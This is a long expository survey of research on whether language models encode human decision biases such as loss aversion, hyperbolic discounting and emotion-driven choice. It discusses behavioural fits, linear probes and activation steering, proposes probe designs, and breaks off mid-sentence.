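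A fitted λ means little if the formula behind it predicts the choices poorly. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of Marks and Vollberg's nine models, partly because it could capture a preference for the sure option when the expected values were equal. But when Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted a wide range of utility functions to six small open models, prospect theory was not the best fit for any of them. The best function predicted as few as 60% of a model's choices, where guessing would get 50%, and as many as 94% for one instruction-tuned model. Wang, Li and Chen warn that many researchers interpret parameters like λ without first checking the fit.

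Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, made the most careful attempt to separate λ from general reluctance. They offered models coin flips with every combination of a gain G and a loss L from $5 to $14, and fitted

P(accept) = σ(β₀ + β_G · G + β_L · L)

with the same σ as in a linear probe. The model is indifferent where the sum in brackets is zero. The slope of that boundary is λ = −β_L / β_G, and the constant β₀ captures a reluctance to bet that doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

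Distinguishing loss aversion from a fixed reluctance to bet requires bets of several sizes. An agent might weigh gains and losses equally but require an extra $3 to accept any bet. When it could lose $10, it would demand a gain of $13, as if its λ were 1.3. When it could lose $5, it would demand $8, as if its λ were 1.6. An agent with a true λ of 1.3 would demand only $6.50 for the smaller bet.

The Qwen3 models had a λ of about 1 by this method when they reasoned before answering. Without such reasoning, the fits for several models made no sense, and in some of them a larger loss made acceptance more likely. Tak and colleagues also tested the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. Loss aversion is a standard explanation for this, since selling the object means losing it. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, as on average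 it would sell household objects for $5.17 but pay $7.89 for them.

The models could still encode information about loss aversion despite this evidence. A person who isn't loss averse can predict that a neighbour will be, and a model could make the same prediction.

Human-looking caution can also be misleading. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. Somebody flips a coin until it comes up heads, and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected payoff is

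½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

but people usually offer only a few dollars. At one standard setting for randomness, 26 of the 28 models also gave a finite bid, and the median was $10.

The researchers then limited the game to 20 flips, which cuts its expected value to $21, and 26 of the 28 models followed the expected value. Half the models had bid $10 or less for the unlimited game, so at least a dozen of them must have offered more for the limited version, even though it can never pay more. A stable attitude to risk therefore can't explain their low bids in the original game, which may well have come from the puzzle's fame and its usual answers. Telling the models to imagine being human raised the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112 across four variations of the game. These counts are rough because the researchers took their standard for "human-like"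 from earlier literature and did not run the same variations on people.

The St. Petersburg game tests risk aversion more than loss aversion. An agent with logarithmic utility and no other money would value a ticket at only $4, so a low bid is consistent with the rational-agent baseline.

### Risk inside the network

Leng and Nguyen, in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, looked for attitudes to risk in the activations of several models. They wrote pairs of prompts that elicited cautious and adventurous answers, then trained a sparse linear probe, which uses only a few of the activations, to tell them apart. The probe gave a single direction, a "risk axis", along which they could order the models' choices between lotteries. Shifting the activations slightly along this axis made the models more or less willing to gamble.

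Steering the models towards risk-seeking also made them more patient when choosing between money now and money later, and steering them towards risk aversion made them less patient. People who avoid risk, by contrast, tend to be more patient. Leng (2026) concluded in a later talk on the work that risk and patience are connected differently in language models and in humans. Steering had only a weak effect on how generously the models shared money, and the effect varied between models.

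This reversal is some evidence that the axis is not a copy of human psychology. It isn't decisive, because the human finding is a correlation between different people, while steering changes one model. People who avoid risk might be patient because of some third trait, such as conscientiousness, that steering leaves alone. Any agent that dislikes risk also has a reason to take money now, because a promise of money next year may not be kept. The steered models behaved this way, so the risk axis might represent general caution.

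Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, used a more elaborate method on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They showed the model two gambles, each with some chance of $0, $50 and $100, and asked it to choose. The winner stayed, a new random gamble replaced the loser, and the model chose again, 3,000 times in all. If the model picks a gamble z′ over the current gamble z with probability

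π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

then, in the long run, it holds each gamble in proportion to π, its preference for that gamble. The researchers thus obtained a map of the model's preferences from simple choices. They then recorded the model's activations as it considered each gamble, fitted a regression that predicted the preferences from the activations, and used the regression's weights as a steering direction.

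Adding this direction made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Steering with it also changed how dangerous the model rated 150 everyday risks, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses. A direction made by contrasting words about risk with words about safety had little effect on the model's gambles. That direction would have been a poor guide to loss aversion because the researchers had listed "loss" as a risk word and "gain" as a safe one.

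The map of Gemma's preferences matched neither of the standard theories. Expected utility predicts that lines joining equally attractive gambles are straight and parallel, and prospect theory predicts that they fan out. This is a reason to doubt that the model had learned prospect theory's account of people and was applying it to its own choices. But the map provides no evidence about λ, because none of its gambles involves a loss. The steering tests did include losses, such as an 80% chance of losing $4,000 against a certain loss of $3,000, but no gamble mixed gains with losses, so λ cancels there too. Steering also changed choices between gains, which shows that the direction carries something other than loss aversion.

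A related study, described on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, estimated the risk attitudes of twelve models from the scores each model gives to the possible answers before it picks one. All twelve were risk averse, but their estimated preferences failed tests of consistency across prompts. A probe trained on one style of prompt might therefore fail on another, as probes for evaluation awareness do.

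### Whether any probe isolates λ

No published probe appears to separate loss aversion from general caution. Leng and Nguyen's risk axis separates cautious answers from adventurous ones, whatever the reason for the caution, and λ could not affect the results in Zhu and colleagues' work. Tak and colleagues measured loss aversion properly in behaviour but did not train a probe for it. Instead, they steered the models with a direction for fear, which seems to increase loss aversion in people. In Qwen3, this raised the constant part of the model's reluctance, so that it required a minimum gain before accepting any risk, and sometimes raised the slope as well. When they prompted the model to act afraid instead, it refused nearly every bet, which left no boundary from which to calculate λ. Even the best-controlled experiment therefore changed general caution along with loss aversion.

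Researchers have had somewhat more success with the reference point, the other component of the theory. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether a model distinguishes a paper loss, such as a drop in the price of a share the investor still holds, from a realised one. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss, hoping to win it back, and fewer after a realised loss. They found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated the two kinds of outcome on new prompts, including some written by a different model. However, steering along this direction barely changed the model's bets. On a scale of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, the average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered towards "realised" or "paper", and the median change was zero.

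They conclude that the model represents the distinction but doesn't use it to choose. That may be right, but the same kind of steering also had little effect when the model only had to label a situation as realised or paper. Steering in one direction raised the share labelled "realised" from 14% to 20%, and steering in the other lowered it to 12%. The intervention may have been too weak to change much of anything.

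A probe for λ would need texts in which general caution and loss aversion predict different choices, such as two versions of a gamble whose stated amounts differ by a constant. In the first text, Mara, the bicycle owner from earlier, can take $10 or flip a coin for $25 or nothing. In the second, she received $10 last week and can now flip a coin to lose $10 or win $15. In both texts, she ends up with $10 if she declines to flip and with $25 or nothing if she flips, so the rational-agent baseline predicts the same choice. General caution would make her less likely to flip in both texts, while loss aversion would make her less likely to flip only in the second. If a direction in the model represents loss aversion, steering along it should change the model's prediction for the second text but not the first. The words "lose" and "win" appear only in the second text, so the researcher would also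 need versions that convey the loss in other ways.

The probe's training labels could come from simulated bettors. The researcher assigns each bettor a loss-aversion coefficient λ between 1 and 3, gives the model a short record of that bettor's past choices, and trains a linear regression to recover λ from the activations. Because the researcher sets each λ, this avoids the dispute over the human average. A successful regression shows only that the model can infer loss aversion from evidence, which a good general-purpose learner might do for any agent. The researcher can then apply the probe to text that introduces an agent with no record of past choices. If the probe gives a λ well above 1 for a person but about 1 for a chess program or an investment fund, the model associates loss aversion with humans in particular.

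### Copying loss aversion from a text

Such a probe would have to account for how readily models pick up loss aversion from what they have just read. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about an invented experiment in which people accepted or refused coin flips to win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. In one version the participants were loss averse, and in the other they welcomed risk. The models then faced the same bets. Qwen had an average λ of 1.74 after reading about the loss-averse participants and 0.94 or slightly less after reading about the risk-takers. GPT-4o's λ moved less, from about 1.07 to between 1.22 and 1.26. The stated number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made no real difference.

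Yechiam and Tarabeih next had each model read the abstract of one of the three reviews that put human λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 before facing the bets. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the review reporting 1.96 and 1.04 after the one reporting 1.07, while Qwen's was 1.17 and 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, its λ was 1.52 and 1.08. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which papers that document a bias make models more biased.

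The experiment with real papers is weaker evidence of copying than the invented experiment, because its prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model following that instruction after reading a paper on loss aversion might reasonably answer as the people in the paper would. The invented experiment had no such instruction.

The small values of λ also need some care. The researchers averaged two ratios: the $6 gain divided by the smallest loss the model refused, and the $6 gain divided by the largest loss it accepted. Consider a model with no loss aversion that accepts a possible loss of $5 and refuses the pointless bet of $6 against $6. Its λ comes out as

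(6/6 + 6/5) / 2 = 1.1

GPT-4o's λ without any paper was 1.09. The researchers interpreted this as slight loss aversion, but a model that maximised expected value would get the same score if it usually turned down the even bet. The difference between 1.09 and 1.79 is too large to explain this way.

A probe might give a positive reading because of a nearby sentence about loss aversion rather than anything the model has learned about people. Training texts should therefore leave out the term and any description of how others chose, unless the researcher includes such a record on purpose. Yechiam and Tarabeih's design also suggests a control, in which a researcher could attribute the same table of choices to people in one text and to trading programs in another, then ask the model to predict how a new member of each group would choose. If its predictions and the probe's readings follow the table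 equally in both cases, the model is copying a pattern of choices regardless of who made them.

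## Hyperbolic discounting

Many people would take $50 now over $70 in two months. If both payments are a year further away, many of the same people would rather wait for the $70, although the extra wait is still two months. The usual explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value fastest at the start of a delay. The human evidence for hyperbolic discounting is firmer than the evidence for loss aversion, but the pattern is less specific to humans, because pigeons and rats discount in much the same way and so do some perfectly rational agents. Researchers have found time easy to decode from language models, but so far their probes detect whether a text is about the near or the distant future, not how a person weighs one against the other.

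### Three discount curves

A discount curve gives the present value V of an amount A that arrives after a delay D. The rational-agent baseline uses the exponential curve

V = A · exp(−rD)

where r is a constant rate. (This is the earlier discount factor in another form, with δ = exp(−r).) The hyperbolic curve is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where the discount rate k sets how steeply value falls. A reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k. If k is 0.013 per day, a common benchmark for adults, that takes 77 days.

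With this k, $70 in 60 days is worth 70 / (1 + 0.013 × 60) = $39.33 today, so the person takes the $50. Pushing both payments back by a year gives

$50 in 365 days: 50 / (1 + 0.013 × 365) = 50 / 5.745 = $8.70

$70 in 425 days: 70 / (1 + 0.013 × 425) = 70 / 6.525 = $10.73

and the person now prefers the $70. As the year goes by, the preference flips back. For a smaller reward S and a larger reward L that arrives g days after it, the flip comes when S is

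gS / (L − S) − 1/k

days away. Here that is 150 − 77 = 73 days.

An exponential discounter never reverses its preference, because the extra year shrinks both values by the same factor. It takes the $50 in both cases if r is above 0.0056 per day and waits for the $70 in both if r is lower.

Economists often use a simpler version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson made popular in 1997 with a study of saving:

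V = A if D = 0

V = β · δ^D · A if D > 0

A β below 1 is a one-off penalty on every reward that isn't immediate. If β is 0.7 and δ is 0.999 per day, $70 in 60 days is worth about $46 today, so a person prefers $50 now. When both payments are in the future, β reduces them by the same proportion, and the person prefers the $70. This person switches to the $50 only when it is available immediately, whereas the hyperbolic discounter switches 73 days earlier. That difference could be useful for a probe, because a researcher can look for a reversal in texts that never mention an immediate reward.

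### The evidence from people

Psychologists often measure k with the Kirby questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a smaller amount now and a larger amount later. Each item has a k at which a hyperbolic discounter would be indifferent, found by solving the formula for k:

k = (A/V − 1) / D

*Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* describes nine groups of three items with similar k values. For example, "$19 now or $25 in 53 days" and "$40 now or $55 in 62 days" both have a k of 0.006. *Selective impairment and a positive recognition bias of the facial emotion recognition* uses a nine-item version, which ranges from $54 today or $55 in 117 days (k = 0.00016) to $11 today or $30 in a week (k = 0.25). People wait on items whose k is higher than their own, so their k can be estimated from the point where they start waiting.

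The questionnaire measures impatience well but is a poor test of whether discounting is hyperbolic. Every item includes an immediate payment, so respondents cannot show a preference reversal. The scoring also assumes the hyperbolic formula, so even an exponential discounter would receive a value of k.

The human value of k varies between studies. In 1999, Kirby and colleagues found 0.013 in a control group and 0.025 in heroin users. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) use these figures as their human benchmark in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. But in *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine*, the healthy controls averaged 0.045 and the opioid-dependent group 0.084. In both studies, k was nearly twice as high in opioid users as in controls, so comparisons between groups of people may be a steadier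 target for a probe than any particular value of k.

According to the review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, hyperbolic functions consistently fit people's choices between delayed rewards very well. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) tested discounting by giving hypothetical choices to 13,629 people in 61 countries. American participants first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and the researchers then raised or lowered the later amount to find roughly where each person switched. Further questions tested for five anomalies, including present bias. In the researchers' example, a present-biased person prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but $550 in two years to $500 in one.

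All five anomalies appeared in every country, and 54% of participants showed at least one. Differences between countries accounted for no more than 8% of the variation in present bias. However, present bias was rarer than the most common of the four main anomalies, which 40.1% of participants showed, so most people did not reverse their preferences.

This is less damaging to the hyperbolic formula than it looks. With the amounts in the example, the formula predicts a reversal only if k is between about 0.00027 and 0.00030 per day. People with a higher k take the $500 both times, and people with a lower k wait both times. Pushing the payments back by ten years instead of one would make every hyperbolic discounter who took the $500 switch. Ruggeri and colleagues adjusted the amounts to each participant's earlier answers, which helps, but they could adjust them only a few times. Anyone testing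 a network has the same problem and should vary the delay as well as the amounts.

The study found that high inflation was associated with steeper discounting of gains, but even a rational agent would want its money sooner if prices were rising fast. It also found that 10.7% of participants showed subadditivity, which means that they discounted more in total over two separate years than over one two-year stretch. Someone who discounts short intervals more heavily, whenever they occur, can produce a curve that looks hyperbolic without ever reversing their preference. Probe texts should therefore rule out inflation and keep the gap between the payments fixed, as the $50 and $70 example does.

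### Pigeons, rats and monkeys

Human discounting experiments grew out of work on animals. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes a typical design, in which one lever gives a rat one food pellet immediately and another gives two pellets after three seconds. The experimenter can trace the animal's discount curve by varying the amounts and delays.

Hyperbolic curves describe many of the results. In *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails*, researchers fitted one to the choices of rats that were about equally likely to choose either lever when the delay was eight seconds. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, review evidence that birds, especially pigeons and starlings, become less patient as a reward approaches. Guarding against one's own impatience isn't uniquely human either. They cite a 1972 experiment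 in which pigeons learned to commit themselves to the larger, later reward before temptation arrived, much as people put money into Christmas savings accounts that they can't easily raid.

The animal evidence has exceptions. *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices* reports that an exponential curve fitted three monkeys' choices better in 85% of cases, though usually not by much. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* discusses the possibility that animals seem impatient because they underestimate the pause that experimenters usually add after the smaller reward to make both options take equally long overall. Making the pause more noticeable reduces their apparent discounting. Still, a hyperbolic curve fits pigeons and rats reasonably well, so it can't by itself be a sign of humans.

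The time scale might be more distinctive. Rewards lose value over seconds for rats and over weeks and months for people. But hungry rats actually wait for food, while people usually answer questions about money, so the comparison isn't fair.

### How a rational agent gets the same curve

In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that uncertainty alone can produce hyperbolic discounting. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) sets out the argument. A promised reward may disappear because the debtor defaults or another animal eats the food. If the chance of this per day, called the hazard rate, is a constant h, the reward survives to time t with probability exp(−ht). An agent that knows h and has no other reason to prefer earlier rewards discounts exponentially at the rate h.

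Now suppose the agent doesn't know h. It thinks low hazards are more likely than high ones, and its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k:

f(h) = (1/k) · exp(−h/k)

To find the probability that the reward survives, the agent averages exp(−ht) over these beliefs:

∫₀^∞ exp(−ht) · (1/k) · exp(−h/k) dh

= (1/k) · ∫₀^∞ exp(−h(t + 1/k)) dh

= (1/k) / (t + 1/k)

= 1 / (1 + kt)

The agent's discount curve is exactly hyperbolic, yet the agent fits the rational-agent baseline because it maximises expected value and follows Bayes' rule. The curve flattens because a reward that has lasted a long time probably has a low hazard, so it is likely to last a little longer.

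People may discount delayed rewards partly because they think they are less likely to receive them. In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, participants' estimates of their chance of receiving a reward fell hyperbolically with the delay, and fell faster in people who discounted more steeply.

Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's agent doesn't go back on its plans. Asked today, it prefers $50 now to $70 in 60 days and prefers the $70 when both are a year further off, just like the hyperbolic discounter. But suppose the year passes and neither payment has disappeared. By Bayes' rule, the agent's average estimate of the hazard is now

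k / (1 + 365k) = 0.013 / 5.745 ≈ 0.0023

and $70 in 60 days is worth about $62, so it still waits. The hyperbolic discounter, who keeps the same k, takes the $50. A researcher who asks about both pairs of payments on the same day therefore can't tell these two agents apart, and has to return to the distant pair when it has become the near one.

But even a change of mind over time has rational explanations. Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird that can watch only one of two bushes. The blackberries are worth more, but the raspberries should ripen sooner, and either might ripen early. As days pass without fruit, early ripening becomes less likely. This lowers the expected value of the blackberries more, because they are worth more, and at some point the bird does best to switch to the raspberries.

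An agent that maximises its reward per unit of time can also reverse. Story and colleagues give the derivation. If even an "immediate" reward takes a short time m to collect, the agent is indifferent between a small reward r and a larger reward R after a further delay d when

r / m = R / (m + d), so r = R / (1 + d/m)

This is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1/m. In the table, all four agents have parameters that match the earlier example.

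| Agent | $50 now or $70 in 60 days | Both payments a year further off | The distant pair again, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential discounter (r = 0.013) | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Hyperbolic discounter (k = 0.013) | $50 | $70 | $50 |
| Agent unsure of the hazard (mean 0.013) | $50 | $70 | $70 |
| Reward-rate maximiser (m = 77 days) | $50 | $70 | $50 |

A probe for preference reversals might therefore not distinguish a human from an artificial forager that learned to collect as much food per minute as possible. A discount curve can apparently arise even without learning to forage, since researchers have reported one in Arithmetic-GPT, a language model trained on arithmetic. Texts can rule out some of these explanations by stating that a bank guarantees both payments, that the dates are fixed and that the person can still earn money elsewhere while waiting. A rational agent that believed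 all this would have much less reason to discount steeply and no reason to reverse its preference.

### What the time-horizon probes decode

Published work on language models mostly uses a simpler contrast. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) builds a "myopia" direction for Llama-2-7B-Chat from questions such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. A hyperbolic discounter would take the $10 only if k were above (100/10 − 1) / 7 ≈ 1.29 per day, about a hundred times the human benchmark, so hardly anyone would choose it. A direction built from such questions may therefore represent how unusual an answer is as much as how impatient it is.

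Three 2026 studies, all co-authored by Justin Shenk, looked more closely at how models represent time. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained probes on sentences that differed only in a time phrase, such as "The household should allocate funds to emergency savings this afternoon" and the same sentence ending "in five years". A second set implied the timescale without time words, by describing a household as either covering its utility costs or planning its estate. The best probe for each model was about 99% accurate on both sets, compared with roughly 50% with shuffled labels.

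Another test used ten delays, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years", in otherwise identical sentences about waiting for an event. Gupta and Shenk measured each delay's position along the probe's direction and found that it grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of days. Averaged across layers, the share of variation explained by the logarithm was between 90.5% and 95.4%, depending on the model.

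This is tempting evidence for hyperbolic discounting, because a logarithmic sense of time can produce it. Suppose an agent experiences a delay of D days as s = ln(1 + kD) and discounts exponentially in s, at a rate of 1. Then

V = A · exp(−s) = A / (1 + kD)

But a network can store time on a logarithmic scale and still convert it back to a linear one before making a choice. A logarithmic scale is also convenient for any quantity that ranges from one day to five centuries. The sentences contained no payments to compare, so the experiment measured how the models represent delay, not how delay changes value.

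Gupta and Shenk also report almost no overlap between the attention heads (which move information between tokens) that represent the time horizon most strongly and those that control it. Pythia-12B correctly labeled the sentences with explicit time phrases as short-term or long-term only 63% of the time, although a probe on its activations reached 99%. So the probes read at least some information that the model doesn't use well.

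Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained probes to distinguish short-term from long-term options in one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Accuracy peaked at 99.2% at layer 26 of 36, and a probe trained on options without explicit time words still scored above 95% on options that had them. This is good evidence that the probe detects more than particular time words. However, accuracy was already about 80% at the earliest layer, which suggests that vocabulary alone was enough to classify many of the options. Their main control, shuffling the labels, can't rule this out because it also breaks the link between the words and the labels.

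Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the probe's best layer. At layer 22, the strongest setting that left the text intact made the long-term option about 3.4 times as likely relative to the short-term one. In open-ended answers, the model talked about triage when steered towards the short term and about strategy when steered towards the long term. These results show that the direction affects behaviour, but also that it carries a whole style of thinking about problems.

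The same researchers gave the Kirby questionnaire to several models. Qwen3-4B had a discount rate (k) of 0.0025, and Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude each had 0.0016, about five to eight times lower than the human 0.013. The researchers report three to eight times lower because they include a run in which they told Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin user, which raised its k to 0.0041.

Even this gap depends on the method. When the researchers varied the later payment in each item until Qwen3-4B switched, its median k was 0.018, slightly above the human benchmark, and some items gave values many times higher. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it often never switched, and in one case it chose $31 now over $620 in a week. Another test offered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller payment could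 meet. It chose the ten-year payment about half the time, and mostly picked whichever option was listed first. Choices this unstable probably don't follow any one discount curve, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the hyperbolic fit for language models as an open question.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, came closest to measuring discounting. They took the difference between Qwen3-32B's average activations for long-term and short-term answers. As a probe, this direction was 96% accurate on new answers with explicit time phrases and 77% accurate on answers without them. They then used it to steer the model on questions that offered money now or a larger amount later, which they had not used to build the direction. For each of 12 delays between an hour and ten years, they estimated how many times larger the later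 payment had to be for the model to choose it.

The average multiple was 2.67 without steering. Strong steering at layer 40 raised it to 8.34 when directed towards the short term, and equally strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random directions of the same size had smaller and inconsistent effects. A person with a k of 0.013 would average about 3.5 over the same delays, so the unsteered model was only somewhat more patient.

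Mráz and Shenk warn that their direction may mix time with urgency, abstraction or strategic scope. In one of their examples, a system fails, and the short-term priority is "containing the spreading damage before it escalates", while the long-term one is "redesigning the architecture to prevent recurrence". These priorities differ in urgency and abstraction at least as much as in timing. The direction may also overlap with attitudes to risk, since Leng and Nguyen's risk axis also changed models' patience. The transfer to money shows that the direction affects patience, but doesn't rule out that it represents other things too.

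### Whether anyone has decoded the curve or the reversal

The probes in these three studies learned to separate short time horizons from long ones, but none decoded the hyperbolic curve or a preference reversal. An exponential discounter also has to distinguish short horizons from long ones, so a network could represent dates perfectly and still use them to predict only rational planners.

Mráz and Shenk's design could test the shape of the discount curve with little extra work. The multiple at which the model agrees to wait is the reciprocal of its discount curve. For a hyperbolic discounter it equals 1 + kD, which rises linearly with the delay D, and for an exponential discounter it equals exp(rD), which rises ever more steeply. Researchers could fit both formulas to the 12 delays and see whether steering changes only the rate or also the shape. To test for a reversal, they would need to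 add choices in which both payments are in the future, because every choice in the original design included an immediate payment.

The amounts would need adjusting to the model. An agent with Qwen3-4B's questionnaire k of 0.0025 would always prefer $70 to $50 paid 60 days earlier, so it would show no reversal on that pair even if its discount curve were perfectly hyperbolic. If the later payment were $55 instead, the agent would take the $50 when it was available today, but would prefer to wait the extra 60 days for the $55 if the $50 were more than 200 days away.

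A probe for a signature the model attributes to somebody else could use two texts about Mara, the bicycle owner. In one, a bank will pay her $50 in 10 days or $70 in 70 days. In the other, it will pay her $50 in 100 days or $70 in 160 days. If her k is 0.013, she takes the $50 in the first text and the $70 in the second. An exponential discounter makes the same choice in both, and the quasi-hyperbolic discounter from earlier waits for the $70 both times. Neither text contains the word "now" or "today", so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting those words.

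Steering could then separate a reversal from general impatience. A direction for general impatience should raise the model's predicted probability that Mara takes the $50 in both texts, while a direction for the reversal should mainly change the first. A third text would let Mara choose again from the second pair 90 days later, which would distinguish a person who changes her mind from Sozou's patient agent. The researcher could also replace Mara with a pension fund. If the model predicts the same change of mind for the fund, it has learned a general rule about delayed payments rather than something about people.

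## Emotion-driven choice

Mara, the bicycle owner from earlier, runs from an aggressive dog on her way to work. That afternoon, somebody offers her a choice between $10 and a coin flip that pays $25 if she wins. The dog has nothing to do with the coin flip, so a rational agent would choose as it would on any other day. If the fright makes Mara take the $10, emotion has driven her choice in a way the rational-agent baseline doesn't predict.

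Emotions are among the easiest parts of human psychology to find inside a language model. But most research examines the information models contain about emotions, and only a little tests whether a passing emotion distorts an unrelated decision. Even in people, this distortion is smaller and less certain than commonly assumed.

### Knowing about fear and predicting what it does

A network might represent fear as a concept, which would let it connect "trembling" with "panic" or explain what the word means. It might also attribute fear to someone, such as Mara when the dog appears. Neither requires anything beyond the rational-agent baseline, because a rational agent would also run from a dangerous dog, and the network could treat "afraid" as shorthand for "expects harm and wants to avoid it". The network departs from that baseline only when it predicts that Mara's fear will change an unrelated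 choice. Psychologists call an emotion incidental when it is unrelated to the choice at hand.

A choice driven by an incidental emotion can sometimes fit the baseline. Tak and colleagues describe two views in research on how emotion affects people's choices. In one, emotion overrides deliberation and makes choices inconsistent. In the other, it temporarily changes what people want, and they still choose consistently. If Mara is so shaken that another disappointment today would hurt unusually badly, taking the $10 could be the best choice for her. A researcher can mostly rule out this explanation by scheduling the coin flip for next month, when she will have calmed down.

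### Fear, anger and risk in people

The classic evidence that two unpleasant emotions can affect decisions differently comes from *Fear, anger, and risk* (Lerner and Keltner, 2001). Lerner and Keltner predicted that fear and anger would have opposite effects, because frightened people tend to see events as uncertain and beyond their control, whereas angry people tend to see them as certain and controllable. In their experiments, fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and riskier choices. The angry participants' estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people, which conflicts with theories that sort emotions only into good and bad.

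The part about choice has not replicated well. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated the first three of the four original experiments with 780 Americans. The results supported the theory for optimism about the future in general, but not for optimism about negative events or for preferences between certain and risky options.

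These three experiments are also the wrong kind of test for a departure from the baseline, because they measured how fearful or angry people generally are, and a fearful temperament may come with a more cautious utility function. The fourth experiment induced the emotions, which is closer to what happens to Mara, but Lu and colleagues left it for later research.

Reviews of experiments on incidental emotion give a better idea of the effect. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (Marini, 2023) combined 114 effects from 26 articles and found that fear made people slightly more averse to risk, while anger, happiness and sadness had no effect on average. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022), which covers 28 experiments, supports the theory somewhat more, reporting that different emotions have different effects, partly in the predicted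 directions.

An average effect of zero for anger could hide real effects in some people or situations. In three experiments, *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) found that incidental anger was significantly more likely to produce risky choices in men than in women. The angry men also earned more, because the tasks rewarded risk. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, participants saw frightened or angry faces before they gambled. Fear made them more cautious and anger made them bolder, but only when the experimenters described the options as gains.

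Fear and anger both have drawbacks as probe targets. Fear's effect on choice has stronger evidence in humans, but it is small and looks just like general caution. Anger would be easier to distinguish from caution because it should increase risk-taking, but its average effect may be zero.

The choice is less awkward if the aim is to find out what a network has learned from human writing. The 2017 paper notes that writers since Aristotle have described anger in one situation carrying over into risky behaviour in another. A network trained on such writing may predict a much larger effect than psychologists can measure. Its prediction would still reflect something human, but more what people believe about emotions than how emotions affect them.

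### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic have made the most detailed study of emotions inside a language model. They derived directions for 171 emotion words from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters with each emotion. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the stories convey it in other ways. For example, an angry man's computer mouse creaks in his grip, and a calm cook keeps chopping vegetables after hearing that the head chef has left. A direction built from these stories can't simply detect the word "angry", although it might detect stock phrases about sweaty palms and pounding hearts.

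Removing the directions that accounted for half of the variation in emotionally neutral dialogues made the readings less noisy from one token to the next, but the main findings held without this correction.

Another version of the Tylenol test adds to the evidence that the directions respond to meaning. A user writes cheerfully that all the pain is gone after taking 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between the two messages, but in the later layers the reading for "terrified" was higher for the dangerous dose, especially just before the model's answer. The user sounds cheerful in both messages, so the reading must reflect something about the situation instead of the user's stated mood.

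However, the test doesn't show that the direction represents human fear. Any agent that looks after somebody's health needs to distinguish a safe dose from a lethal one, and a plain estimate of expected harm would also rise with the dose.

The emotion directions varied mainly along a dimension that matched how pleasant people find each emotion, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human study. The second dimension matched how intense or arousing people find each emotion, with a correlation of 0.66. Psychologists have long used these two dimensions to describe human emotion. But neither is specific to humans, because almost any kind of agent might represent how well things are going and how urgent they are.

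*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) lists pairs of emotions that differ mainly in one respect. Guilt concerns an act, while shame concerns the whole self. Embarrassment depends on an audience, but guilt doesn't. Anger is a response to a slight against oneself, and indignation is a response to the violation of a norm. A general model of agents has little use for these distinctions, so a probe that separated guilt from shame on new stories would be better evidence of human modelling than one that separated happy from sad.

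### How the directions affect choices

The experiment on Claude's preferences among 64 activities presented every possible pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. Being trusted with something important to someone had an Elo score of 2,465, formatting data into tables and spreadsheets scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. An activity's score correlated positively with its reading for "blissful" (r = 0.71) and negatively with its reading for "hostile" (r = −0.74).

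The effects of steering, a gain of 212 points for "blissful" and a loss of 303 for "hostile", are easier to judge as probabilities. On the usual chess scale, an activity rated d points above its rival wins with probability

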